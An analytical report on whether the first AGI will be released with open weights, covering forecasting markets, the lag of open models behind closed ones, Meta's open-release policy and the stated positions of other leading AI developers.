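# Will the first AGI be released with open weights?

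## What the question asks, how far open models trail and what forecasters say

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches capable humans across nearly all intellectual work, though definitions differ. Some AI developers publish their models so that anyone can download and run them, while others keep the models on their own computers and sell access. Whether the first AGI will be downloadable depends on which developer builds it, whether that developer would gain by giving it away, and whether safety rules or governments would allow it.

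In such a release, the developer mainly hands over a file of weights, the numbers a model learns during training. Whoever holds the weights can run the model without its maker's permission and can alter it by training it further. The file may be enormous. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the launch post for the Chinese company's flagship, describes a "3T-class" model, meaning roughly three trillion weights. A model that size is too large for a laptop, but a business with a rack of servers can run it.

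An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, even if its developer withholds information about the data and code. Outsiders can use a closed model only through the developer's own service or a licensed partner's. People often use "open-source AI" loosely to mean open weights, but the strict definition also requires the data information, code and licence needed to study and rebuild the model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which includes the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. The research institute Epoch AI sorts downloadable models by licence into unrestricted, restricted-use and non-commercial, and Moonshot alone has models in two of those groups. A strictly open-source AGI would depart from nearly all current industry practice, whereas some developers already release models with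 open weights.

### Three choices in the wording

The answer depends partly on how AGI is defined. In late October 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, a site that pools its users' estimates, was September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI system and November 2030 for the first "general" system, which has a more demanding definition. A different developer might be leading by the later date. If the leading models of 2026 already qualify as AGI, the answer is no, because those models are closed.

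"First" is ambiguous too. If a closed laboratory finished an AGI in January and used it only in-house, and an open developer published one in June, the first AGI built would be closed but the first published would be open. People who write forecasting questions have tended to go by publication, perhaps because a bet on a secret system can't be settled. On the play-money prediction market Manifold, the rules of *What will be true about the first AGI* exclude any system that the public cannot use, even if it has passed the required test. In Manifold's *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?*, the winner has to achieve AGI and be the first to reveal it, and a demonstration is enough.

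The answer may also depend on when the weights must appear. Kimi K3.1 Pro went on sale as an online service on 23 October 2026. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that day that the model was not yet open but that Moonshot had promised the weights by 4 November. Moonshot met that date, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported that the files were on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. One of the world's strongest "open" models was therefore closed for twelve days. Mozilla's ranking of the top ten models has a separate category for weights that a developer has promised but not yet released. Few people mind such a wait for an ordinary model, but with an AGI, twelve days might be long enough for the developer or its government to reconsider the release.

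A fairly strict reading keeps the question interesting. On this reading, the answer is yes only if the first AGI anyone builds has its weights released at launch or on a date the developer names at launch. A downloadable AGI released some months after a closed one is a separate event, and the lags measured below make it much more likely.

### A formula for the chance

On that reading the arithmetic is simple. For each developer, multiply the chance that it is first by the chance that it would release the weights if it were first, then add up the results:

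P(first AGI is open) = Σ P(developer is first) × P(it releases the weights, given that it is first)

In this purely illustrative example, the closed laboratories together have a 0.90 chance of building the first AGI and a 0.01 chance of releasing its weights if they do. The developers that now publish their best models have chances of 0.08 and 0.50, and everybody else has chances of 0.02 and 0.30. The probability that the first AGI is released with open weights is then 0.90 × 0.01 + 0.08 × 0.50 + 0.02 × 0.30 = 0.009 + 0.040 + 0.006 = 0.055, or 5.5%.

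Most of that total comes from the middle term, so it is sensitive to a guess about what a few companies would do in a situation they have never faced. Lowering their release probability from 0.50 to 0.10 reduces the total to 2.3%. The closed laboratories' release probability also matters, because it is multiplied by their large chance of building AGI first. Raising that release probability from 0.01 to 0.05 adds 3.6 percentage points to the total, about as much as nearly doubling the open developers' chance of being first.

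A developer's record is an unreliable guide to the second factor, because a company that has published every flagship so far did so while it was behind. A company whose model ranks fifth gives up little by publishing it, since customers who want the best are already paying someone else, and free copies bring users and attention. The owner of the only AGI would be giving away the thing every customer wants. According to Epoch AI, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States, while the strongest open-weight models of 2026 have been mostly Chinese. The makers of those open models have not yet had to decide whether to publish a model that leads the field.

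Even so, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) says that companies "flip-flop" on openness, and attributes their choices to government strategy, chief executives' ideology and business incentives. Any of these could raise or lower the second factor. A founder who believes in open release on principle might go ahead with it despite great sacrifice, though an estimate of 0.90 for such a developer would rest more on the founder's character than on a track record.

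### How far behind open models are

The first factor in the formula depends partly on how close open developers are to the lead. This is usually measured as lag, the time between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. Several groups measured the lag in 2026, and their estimates ranged from about two months to about seven, depending on the date, the skill and the method.

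*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026) compares models by their scores on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a composite index. It counts the days from the release of the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high as a given open model to the release of the open model's weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which the American company Anthropic had released 64 days earlier. The lags of earlier flagships show no steady trend, at 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, came out on 1 December 2026, about 175 days behind.

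This kind of lag grows by a day every day until the next open release. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had grown by 29 days to 93, and a newer closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had raised the top score to 368, against Kimi's 337. Lags measured at release therefore show open developers when they are closest to the leading closed models.

Epoch AI avoids this by averaging the lag over every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, its researchers took the best open model available and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The scores come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models). Because these scores are uncertain, the researchers resampled the underlying results and recomputed the index each time. They counted an open model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at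 least 5% of the resamplings. The average lag was four months, up from three in their study of January 2023 to October 2025. The 5% rule favors open models. If the open model's best estimate had to be higher than the closed model's, the lag would be six months.

Mozilla used data from the evaluation group METR, which rates a model by the length of the tasks, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. Mozilla's fit gives a lag of about 4.4 months and a ratio of 1.74 between closed and open task lengths. If the task length of closed models doubles every 5.5 months, these two figures are equivalent, because 4.4 months of growth multiplies it by 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74. The lag is close to Epoch's four months, which is reassuring because task length and benchmark averages could easily have given different lags.

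The average lag hides large differences between skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts the lag in cybersecurity at six to seven months as of October 2026, with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open model. It also reports a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Researchers at the British government's AI Security Institute found smaller lags on 70 narrow cybersecurity tasks. The earlier GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro trailed by five months. In Mozilla's survey, open models lead or tie in building website interfaces, but in professional knowledge work Claude Fable 5 beats Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which means graders prefer its work in roughly five out of eight comparisons. An AGI has to be good at nearly everything, so the skills where open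 models trail most should count for more here than the average.

These measures are easy to mix up. In May 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) took this as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink. That may be right, but Amodei was talking about hacking, and the benchmarks mostly measured other things. Epoch's October figure for cybersecurity is still within his range, at the lower end.

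All of these comparisons cover only models that the public can use, which biases them as evidence about who will be first. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and Epoch points out that leading closed laboratories do not always release their most capable models, for safety, commercial or competitive reasons. Open developers also finish their models some time before publishing them, so the measured lag is off only by the difference between the two delays, but the true lag is very probably longer. Epoch also finds that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers tune them more to the public tests, so the comparisons may underestimate the lag for this reason too.

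A single set of benchmarks may not be suited to comparing models from every year. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, argue that each benchmark is useful only for a period. It is designed to distinguish the models of its day, and it stops doing so once developers have improved their models enough that all of them score near the top. They divide the history of language models into periods of early scaling, reasoning and agentic work, and ran separate tests for each. By their account, each period begins when a frontier laboratory makes a large advance, and the other developers then work out how it was done and close the gap in half the time it took in the previous period.

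That last finding is the best evidence for optimism about open models, but it also suggests that they will be far behind if AGI arrives through a new research advance. AGI would then arrive at the start of a period, when the gap is widest. The four-month average covers both quiet stretches and jumps, so it would understate the lead of closed models at that point. If AGI comes through gradual progress instead, the average is a fairer guide and open models have a better chance of being first.

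### Whether a follower can take the lead

Followers catch up partly by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one. The student learns from the teacher's worked answers and so skips much of the trial and error that produced them. *Keeping up with the GPTs* sets out how much this might help what its author calls "compute-poor" laboratories, which have about a tenth of the leaders' computing power. (In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.) The evidence is patchy. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into a smaller one of 32 billion weights, the student scored 94.3% on a mathematics test against the teacher's 97.3%, and 62.1% against 71.5% on graduate-level science questions. A student of 1.5 billion weights scored only 33.8% on the science questions. Epoch AI roughly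 estimates that distillation cuts the computing power a follower needs several-fold, though probably by less than a factor of ten.

A model distilled from an existing AGI, though, cannot be the first AGI. Copying published or leaked methods also leaves a laboratory behind. Even if it understood a rival's new model on the day of release, it would need, say, three months for its own training run, and the rival would make further progress in that time. Of the three routes that Epoch considers, only original innovation gives a laboratory with less compute a way to overtake the leaders.

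On the other side, catching up puts a laboratory within reach of the lead. Once distillation has brought it close to the leaders, it can put its own computing power into a single new idea, and laboratories short of computing power have reason to gamble on ideas that save a lot of it. DeepSeek trained R1 with an estimated tenth of the computing power behind OpenAI's o1, the model it was chasing, though the figure for o1 is speculative. Epoch does not rule out that another breakthrough on that scale could put a follower ahead of the leaders. But the leaders also read their rivals' papers and can pay more for researchers. They can keep their strongest models private so that rivals cannot distill them, and they can run more copies of their best AI to speed up their own research. I find the argument against a compute-poor winner stronger, but because it rests on a shortage of computing power,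 it would not apply to a rich laboratory that chose to publish its weights.

### A forecast of zero lag

*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026), published in June 2026 by a founder of the AI company Doubleword, plots open models' lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index month by month and fits a straight line to its decline since the summer of 2024. The line reaches zero around 3 December 2026. But across 18 benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, the average lag stayed almost flat, at just under five months for the whole period. The lag in coding fell from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most of the other benchmarks grew moderately.

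On 3 December itself, Raschka's figure was 93 days. That doesn't quite refute the line, because Raschka used the Progress Index, which he chose partly because the tests inside the Intelligence Index change between versions. On Dborin's index, open models came closer. Willison reported a score of 55 for Kimi K3.1 Pro at its October launch. Claude Opus 5.5 still led with 58, while three other leading closed models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, scored 53. So the line had the direction right for that index.

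Mozilla's doubling times can be extrapolated the same way. In its fit, open models' task lengths double every 3.9 months and closed models' every 5.5, so two such curves starting 4.4 months apart would meet in about eleven months. Extending the curves further would put open models ahead, but copying and distillation can only close a lag, and taking the lead requires original research. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, says closed models have stayed about six months ahead for several years and will probably continue to do so.

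### What forecasters say

None of the AGI questions that Metaculus listed on 26 October 2026 asks whether the first AGI will have open weights. A 2024 version of Manifold's market on what will be true of the first AGI listed twenty statements, including one about whether a humanoid robot would use it, but none about open weights. Its 28 traders gave an 89% chance to a US developer, 34% to a Chinese one and 32% to one from the EU. These add up to 155%, which suggests that the traders weren't checking the probabilities against each other.

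The closest substitutes are questions about how far open models lag behind closed ones. Nicholas Carlini, a computer-security researcher, wrote one in 2024 that users copied to Manifold. It asks how much time separates the release of the best open model from that of the earliest closed model that matched it on average across a diverse range of benchmarks. The accompanying text put the lag at about two years, counting from GPT-4 to Llama 3 405B. Raschka's method gives 71 days for essentially the same open model because it uses a later closed model for comparison.

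The Manifold market *Is LeCun right that open-source AI will soon become 'unbeatable'?* took its wording from an October 2023 statement by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist: "Open source AI models will soon become unbeatable. Period." A yes required open models to be decisively more powerful or more cost-efficient than closed ones by the end of 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, judged the market, which drew 403 traders and resolved no. The test was demanding, as several commenters complained, and open models could still be very good value despite the result.

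Open models have met some lower bars, though. Metaculus' *Will there be an open-source LLM with the capabilities of GPT 4*, a question with 63 forecasters and a deadline at the end of 2026, resolved yes. In *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1*, RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023) asked 126 Metaculus forecasters about successive years. The 2024 question resolved no, the 2025 question resolved yes, and Metaculus annulled the 2026 question. A follower can match an old model or reach the frontier, so neither result is much evidence about who will build AGI first.

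Market prices on broader questions are harder to use. In March 2026, Manifold traders put 74% on open models remaining at least a year behind, which seems inconsistent with every measurement above. They put 32% on open-source AI "winning" through 2028. An earlier version of that question, *Will open-source AI win (through 2025)?*, resolved at 7%. Its criteria combined output, real-world use and prestige, which left a lot to the judge's discretion.

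The first factor in the formula has a direct forecast. In Metaculus' *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025), 61 forecasters gave Google's parent company Alphabet 34.6%, OpenAI 21.2% and Anthropic 18.2%, a total of 74% for three companies whose strongest models are all closed. Metaculus forecasters also gave an 87% chance that the winner would be part of a for-profit corporation and an 11% chance that it would be a government project. The closest forecast for the second factor is about regulation. In a 2024 version of Metaculus' *Before 2028, will powerful open-source AI be regulated more tightly* than closed AI in the United States, ten forecasters put the chance at 25%.

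## Meta's promise of open AGI and the business case for giving one away

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has the money to compete for the lead in AI and a history of publishing its models. In January 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced in a video that the company was working on AGI. In the caption, which VentureBeat quoted, he wrote that Meta's long-term vision was to "build general intelligence, open source it responsibly" and make it widely available.

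After interviewing Zuckerberg that month, a reporter for The Verge wrote, in a passage carried by the site cur.at, that the decision on whether to open an AGI would ultimately be Zuckerberg's and that he was not ready to commit either way. By April, his promise had two conditions, that release be safe and that it be good for Meta. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that Meta had not promised to release everything it made, and would hold a model back if its abilities changed in kind and release no longer seemed responsible. When the host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked whether he would open a model that had cost $10 billion, Zuckerberg said he would, as long as doing so was helping Meta.

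### From Llama to Muse

In July 2024 Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model, and Zuckerberg argued in an accompanying letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, that releasing them was good for Meta's business. Meta's models then fell behind competitors. When Zuckerberg returned to the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2025, the host pointed out that the new Llama 4 Maverick ranked 35th on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. Zuckerberg later conceded that Llama 4 had been off course, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*. He rebuilt the company's AI work around a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

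Meta's wording changed along with its staff. In *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter of 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source." The new group's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026 with closed weights. Meta offered outside access only as a private preview for selected partners, which made Muse Spark even more proprietary than its rivals' paid models (Fortune, 2026). Meta said it hoped to open later versions.

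Meta had a safety reason and a commercial one for not opening Muse Spark at launch. Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer, told Bloomberg that several risks, especially biological ones, had been high early in the model's training (remarks reproduced in telecomlive.in's *Meta’s highest paid employee Alexandr Wang ‘admits’ the company’s previous AI policy*). Before the launch, Axios had reported that Meta also wanted to keep some pieces proprietary before opening any version (quoted by Siegler). Nobody outside Meta can tell which reason counted for more. The safety problem seems only to have delayed an open release, since Meta opened a later version of the same model six months afterwards.

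Zuckerberg announced that change of course on 10 August 2026 in a second long letter, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. The same day, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a small open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, and promised to release the weights of the much larger Muse Spark 1.2 within a few weeks, as Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported. Muse Spark 1.2 was then Meta's most advanced model on the market, according to Fortune.

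The weights came out 66 days later, and by then Meta had better models. At the start of September it launched Muse Spark 1.3, which Wang called its biggest jump in performance yet. The Next Web's *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reported that Meta had not decided whether to publish that model's weights. On 12 October, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) announced two models, available through its paid services, that the company called its most capable. Three days later, Meta released the promised weights in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). They were the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, as the title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms.

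Meta kept a much stronger model, Muse Wonder, closed when it opened Muse Spark Open. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) judged Muse Wonder to be behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks and similar to the best models from OpenAI and Google. He placed Muse Spark Open behind Chinese open models released in July and August. Extra safety training probably explains little of the gap, since he estimates that it lowered the open model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index by about one point. Wang has since said that, for security and performance reasons, Meta usually does not open its most advanced technology (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*).

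Even among the models Meta opens, the licence terms get stricter as the models get stronger. Glimmer has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, while the stronger Muse Spark Open has a custom licence with commercial limits. If that pattern continued up to AGI, Meta would sell its first AGI and publish something weaker.

### The 2024 argument, applied to an AGI

In the July 2024 letter, Zuckerberg wrote that building products for the iPhone, which Apple controls, had taught him not to let Meta depend on a competitor's AI. Meta also needed other developers to use its model, he argued, because a model used by only one company attracts few outside tools and improvements. If Meta published Llama, other developers would build on it, and Meta could use their work. He thought Meta would lose little by doing this. Rivals were so close that opening any one model did not mean "giving away a massive advantage",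 and Meta did not sell access to its models, so free copies would not reduce its revenue.

The business case for open weights is good for a company in second or third place, but the owner of the only AGI would be in a different position. One difference is that it wouldn't depend on a supplier. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg About AI*, Zuckerberg described how a closed supplier can change its service overnight or refuse queries it dislikes, which changes the customer's app too. A company that has built an AGI avoids this risk whether or not it publishes the weights. The companies with reason to want an open AGI are the ones that failed to build one. They might pay for an open rival, but it would not be the first AGI.

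An AGI's developer would also gain less from outside developers. In 2024 volunteers and chip companies made Llama cheaper to run and easier to adapt, work Meta would otherwise have paid its own engineers to do. An AGI could do much of that engineering itself, in as many copies as its owner had computers to run. Making its model the standard might still benefit the developer. The Verge's reporter observed in January 2024 that Meta's influence would grow if everyone built on its models. If a second AGI were about to appear with open weights, the first developer might publish quickly to keep the other from becoming the standard. Without such a competitor, customers would come to the only AGI even if its weights were closed.

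Zuckerberg has revised the claim about small advantages. In the August 2026 letter he again says that rivals copy innovations within months, but he now concludes that "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable", because people always want the most advanced model. He was arguing against government rules that delay American releases, not against open weights. Still, it is hard to see why a company that values a two-month lead so highly would give it up by releasing the weights at launch. The first AGI is by definition ahead of everything else, and its lead might grow. The letter also says that a self-improving system could in theory get a hundred times more intelligence, or better, out of each gigawatt of computing. A rival that downloaded the weights could use the same system for its own research.

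Finally, Meta now sells access. It charges developers one cent per image for its Muse Image model, and subscribers to its coding product, Muse Code, get the larger version of Muse Wonder. Its personal agent, also called Muse, comes with roughly 100 million free tokens (pieces of text) a week, and heavier users can buy a subscription. Zuckerberg plans for Meta eventually to take a small cut of the agent's transactions. These prices are low, and *Meta Sparks A Price War*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that Meta can subsidise its models from advertising, which laboratories that depend on subscriptions and access fees cannot do. Losing the revenue from access would therefore hurt Meta less than it would hurt OpenAI or Anthropic, but Meta can no longer say it has no such revenue to lose.

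### What a lead is worth

Fortune reported in April 2026 that Meta had committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing infrastructure for AI, and according to Particle News the company raised its guidance for 2026 capital spending to as much as $145 billion. That covers buildings and chips that will serve many models, so it is not the price of an AGI. At $145 billion a year, Meta would spend about $24 billion in the two months that Zuckerberg considers so valuable.

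A company with an AGI can also open it later, and this matters more than the total cost. The training money is gone either way. What the company has to decide on launch day is whether to publish now or wait until a rival catches up. If being the only seller brings in an extra *m* dollars of profit a month and a rival needs *L* months to match the model, publishing at launch pays only if

gain from opening *L* months sooner > *m* × *L*

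Suppose, for illustration, that *m* is $3 billion. Opening the weights early then has to be worth more than $12 billion if a rival is four months behind, but only about $1.5 billion if the rival is two weeks behind. A big company might spend the smaller sum on goodwill, recruitment or an attempt to set the standard. Once the rival has caught up, the right-hand side is close to zero and the 2024 argument works again.

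By this calculation, the natural policy is to sell access to a model first and release its weights later, which is roughly what Meta did with Muse Spark 1.2. Under that policy people could eventually download an AGI, but the first AGI would not have open weights when it was released.

### Who else earns money from free weights

A developer that gives its model away creates business for other companies. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face all offered the weights of Muse Spark Open for download on the first day, and seven other companies sold access to copies on their own platforms. Meta also listed optimisations for chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and NVIDIA. Apple stands to sell computers, because running the whole model at a desk requires two Mac Studios with 512 gigabytes of memory each.

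These companies might pay for an open AGI because they would profit from it, but they also profit when closed laboratories buy chips and rent data centres. A chip maker that financed an open AGI would get back only the profit on sales that would not have happened if the AGI had been closed, and its competitors would win some of those sales without contributing. Suppose the AGI cost $50 billion, and the chip maker earned 50 cents on each dollar of sales and won 60% of the new business. It would break even only if free weights raised the whole industry's sales by about $167 billion. That is conceivable for a technology that could do most intellectual work, especially if free weights made it cheap enough for far more people to use. But the chip maker would also be competing with its largest customers. Google would be an odd sponsor for another reason, because forecasters think it is the company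 most likely to build the first AGI itself.

Charging the hosts is more practical. Muse Spark Open's licence requires a company to make a separate agreement with Meta if it deploys the model and makes more than $20 million a month across its whole business. Lambert says other prominent open developers have similar clauses so they can take a share of the revenue when someone resells access to their models. A developer could publish an AGI and still charge the largest companies that use it. This would suit a developer with too few computers to meet demand itself.

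The weak point is enforcement. Lambert calls the Muse licence complex and unproven in court. He expects many users to ignore it and Meta to pursue only egregious violations. Almost nobody has obeyed a similar rule requiring products to display the model's name. With an AGI, the developer would have far more reason to sue, but a company in an unfriendly country would also have far more reason to use the weights without paying.

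### Would a company do it anyway?

Meta's business interests are a better reason to expect an open release than its generosity. Zuckerberg expects computing power to stay scarce however intelligent AI becomes. If he is right, companies with huge data centres could still charge for running a free AGI. Meta has the data centres and the advertising income, whereas its main rivals depend on selling access to models at what Zuckerberg calls "very high margins". Publishing an AGI would greatly reduce what those rivals could charge for theirs. Zuckerberg, who founded and controls Meta, has also praised open source for years. If a rival were only weeks behind, Meta could reasonably decide on business grounds to release the weights on launch day.

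But Meta could do most of this damage without publishing the weights. It could sell access to the AGI at cost, which would force down its rivals' prices, and still be able to raise its own price or release the weights later. Published weights cannot be recalled, so a company that was unsure would have good reason to wait. The case against release on launch day is therefore stronger, unless Meta's lead is very short or its founder values openness for its own sake.

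Competition with China changes this less than it may seem to. In the August letter Zuckerberg says America must lead in open-source AI, and Wang wants the centre of that work to remain in the United States. That requires Meta to have the best open model, but it can still keep a stronger one closed. Lambert finds that Western open models attract far more users than Chinese ones of the same size and performance, so Meta may not even have to match the strongest Chinese release. Competition would put serious pressure on Meta only if a Chinese developer were about to release an open-weight AGI.

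### Use by everyone and download by everyone

Zuckerberg's August 2026 letter argues for wide access to superintelligence but does not renew the 2024 promise. He writes that the best path is "delivering superintelligence to everyone", that wide distribution is safer than concentration, and that the most dangerous scenario is for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. He promises everyone an agent that Meta runs, with free versions for billions of people and an auction for those who want more computing power. On weights, he says only that Meta will "resume releasing some open source models soon." In an interview the following month, he said, "It's not that everything we do is open source either."

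A free service would give people much of what they want from an AGI. Privacy is one of the main reasons to run a model at home, but Meta is also working on a private mode in which, Zuckerberg says, even the company could not see a user's information. Users still could not retrain the model, inspect it or keep an old version after Meta withdrew it. Zuckerberg made these complaints about closed suppliers to Stratechery, and Meta's customers could make them about a superintelligence on its servers.

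The letter also changes who decides whether to release a model, which in January 2024 was Zuckerberg's choice. He now writes that nobody should be the sole decision-maker on how superintelligence is deployed, and that Meta is giving its independent board the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether each release meets them. The directors could object to an open AGI on safety grounds, but the letter doesn't give them the power to make Meta publish a model that passes, so management still makes the commercial decision. Zuckerberg acknowledges that Meta is a founder-controlled company, which limits how far the directors could resist him. Meta reported that Muse Spark Open met the thresholds in its safety framework, but did not mention a board review in the launch post.

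## What the other leading developers release and what they withhold

Unlike Zuckerberg in January 2024, no company in this table has explicitly promised to publish an AGI, but DeepSeek and Mistral have made general commitments to open release that would seem to cover one. The table is current as of early December 2026.

| Developer | Best model | Weights | Stated policy at AGI level |
|---|---|---|---|
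| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra series | Closed | Expects to publish less as safety concerns grow |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 | Closed | No promise; worried about misuse |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | No promise |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | Closed | No promise; opens some older models |
| Mistral | Mistral Large 4 | Open | Says it will open its most capable models; chief executive rejects AGI as a goal |
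| DeepSeek | V4 family | Open | Aims for AGI; founder said in 2024 it would not turn closed |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | Open | No promise |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | No promise |
| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max | Closed | Favoured an "open route" in 2025; no promise |

### OpenAI, Google and Anthropic

OpenAI's founders announced in 2015 that they would share their research widely, but in private they expected to share less later. In January 2016 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder who led the research, wrote to Musk and others that as they got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open." He explained that the "open" in the name meant everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that OpenAI was not obliged to share the science. Musk answered "Yup." OpenAI published the exchange in March 2024, after Musk sued it for abandoning its founding aims. The company had already said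 publicly, in its 2018 charter, that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing.

OpenAI has largely kept to that plan. In February 2019 it held back the largest version of GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion weights, for fear of misuse, then published it nine months later. It offered GPT-3 only as a service in 2020 and has kept every flagship since then closed. Soon after DeepSeek published R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in a Reddit question session that he personally thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy (quoted in Willison, 2 February 2025). He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that it wasn't the company's highest priority.

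Six months later OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. The larger one performed nearly as well as o4-mini, a small closed model OpenAI already sold. Two days later the company launched GPT-5, its new closed-weight flagship. Altman's change of strategy had produced a second line of weaker models, while OpenAI kept its best models closed. In August 2026 OpenAI was still using gpt-oss-120b to demonstrate its new chip, according to its *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*. It may have had no newer open model to show, or its engineers may have wanted one that outsiders knew.

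The safety test that OpenAI ran on gpt-oss would be a serious obstacle to releasing an AGI with open weights. Before the release, its researchers trained a copy to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking, and concluded that it still fell short of the company's "High" risk threshold. In September 2026 OpenAI rated its new model, Astra, "Critical", the level above High. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Astra would clearly fail the test that gpt-oss passed, and an AGI from the same company would probably be at least as good at hacking.

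OpenAI also said that Astra marks the beginning of the "AGI era" (International Business Times, *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model*, 2026), which is vaguer than saying Astra is an AGI. OpenAI has not released Astra's weights, and it does not need to release weights to compete on price with developers that do. OpenAI says GPT-6.1 Sol, a closed model from late September, is nearly as good as Astra in coding and professional work, and it costs a fifth as much.

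Google DeepMind sells access to Gemini and, since February 2024, has also released the weights of Gemma, a family of much smaller models built with the same research. Gemma 4's 31-billion-weight version is about a thirtieth of the size of Mistral's open flagship. In February 2024, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he supported open science, but asked how advocates of open models would keep bad actors from repurposing ever more powerful systems. That concern grows with a model's capability, so it would apply most strongly to an AGI. Google and OpenAI both signed an industry letter supporting open weights in July 2026, though Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* noted that both offer mostly closed models.

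Anthropic keeps the weights of all its Claude models closed.

### Musk's promises at xAI

Musk has promised several times to open the models of his company xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. He first did so on 11 March 2024, when he said xAI would open Grok within a week. xAI released the weights of Grok-1 six days later. Grok-1 was then the company's main model, although xAI announced its successor before the end of the month.

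The later promises concerned older models, and xAI was slower to act on them. When Musk launched Grok 3 in February 2025, he said that Grok 2 would become open in the coming months. xAI opened it six months later, when the model was a year old. Dey (2025), in *Musk says xAI open sources Grok 2.5*, reported that Musk planned to do the same with Grok 3 in roughly six months, or about February 2026. That month, Musk answered "Yes" when asked on X whether Grok 3 would be opened. TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) treated the reply as fulfilling his pledge, but he had only repeated it. In late November 2026, nine months after the date he had given, Grok 2.5 was still the latest language model xAI had published.

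None of these promises mentions AGI. Musk came closest to stating a general rule in November 2023, when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that he leaned towards open source with a short delay, perhaps six months. An AGI released under that rule would be closed at launch. If xAI followed its past practice, the public would wait a year or more for the weights, and by then another developer might well have published its own AGI.

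### Mistral

The French company Mistral has made the plainest commitment to open release. Mistral says on the launch page for Mistral Large 4's weights that it is "committed to building the world's most capable models and releasing them openly". Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has long argued that businesses and governments should be able to run and adapt the AI they depend on, and that a few American companies should not control it. Releasing weights also helps Mistral earn money. It sells help with running AI on customers' own machines, and many of those customers would have little use for a model they could not download.

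Mensch, however, doesn't describe AGI as the goal. He told The New York Times in April 2024 that the rhetoric around AGI was about "creating God" and that he did not believe in AGI. A company that rejects the term could still build an AGI, but one that isn't aiming for it will probably spend less on getting there first.

Mistral has also kept some flagships closed. In February 2024 it sold Mistral Large only as a service, and ranked it second to GPT-4 among models generally available through an API. Five months later it published the weights of Large 2 but required a paid licence for commercial use. Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, was closed. Mistral's current run of open flagships began with Large 3 on 2 December 2025. For that model, the European Open Source AI Index (2026) found weights under a permissive licence but no training code and no datasheet describing the data.

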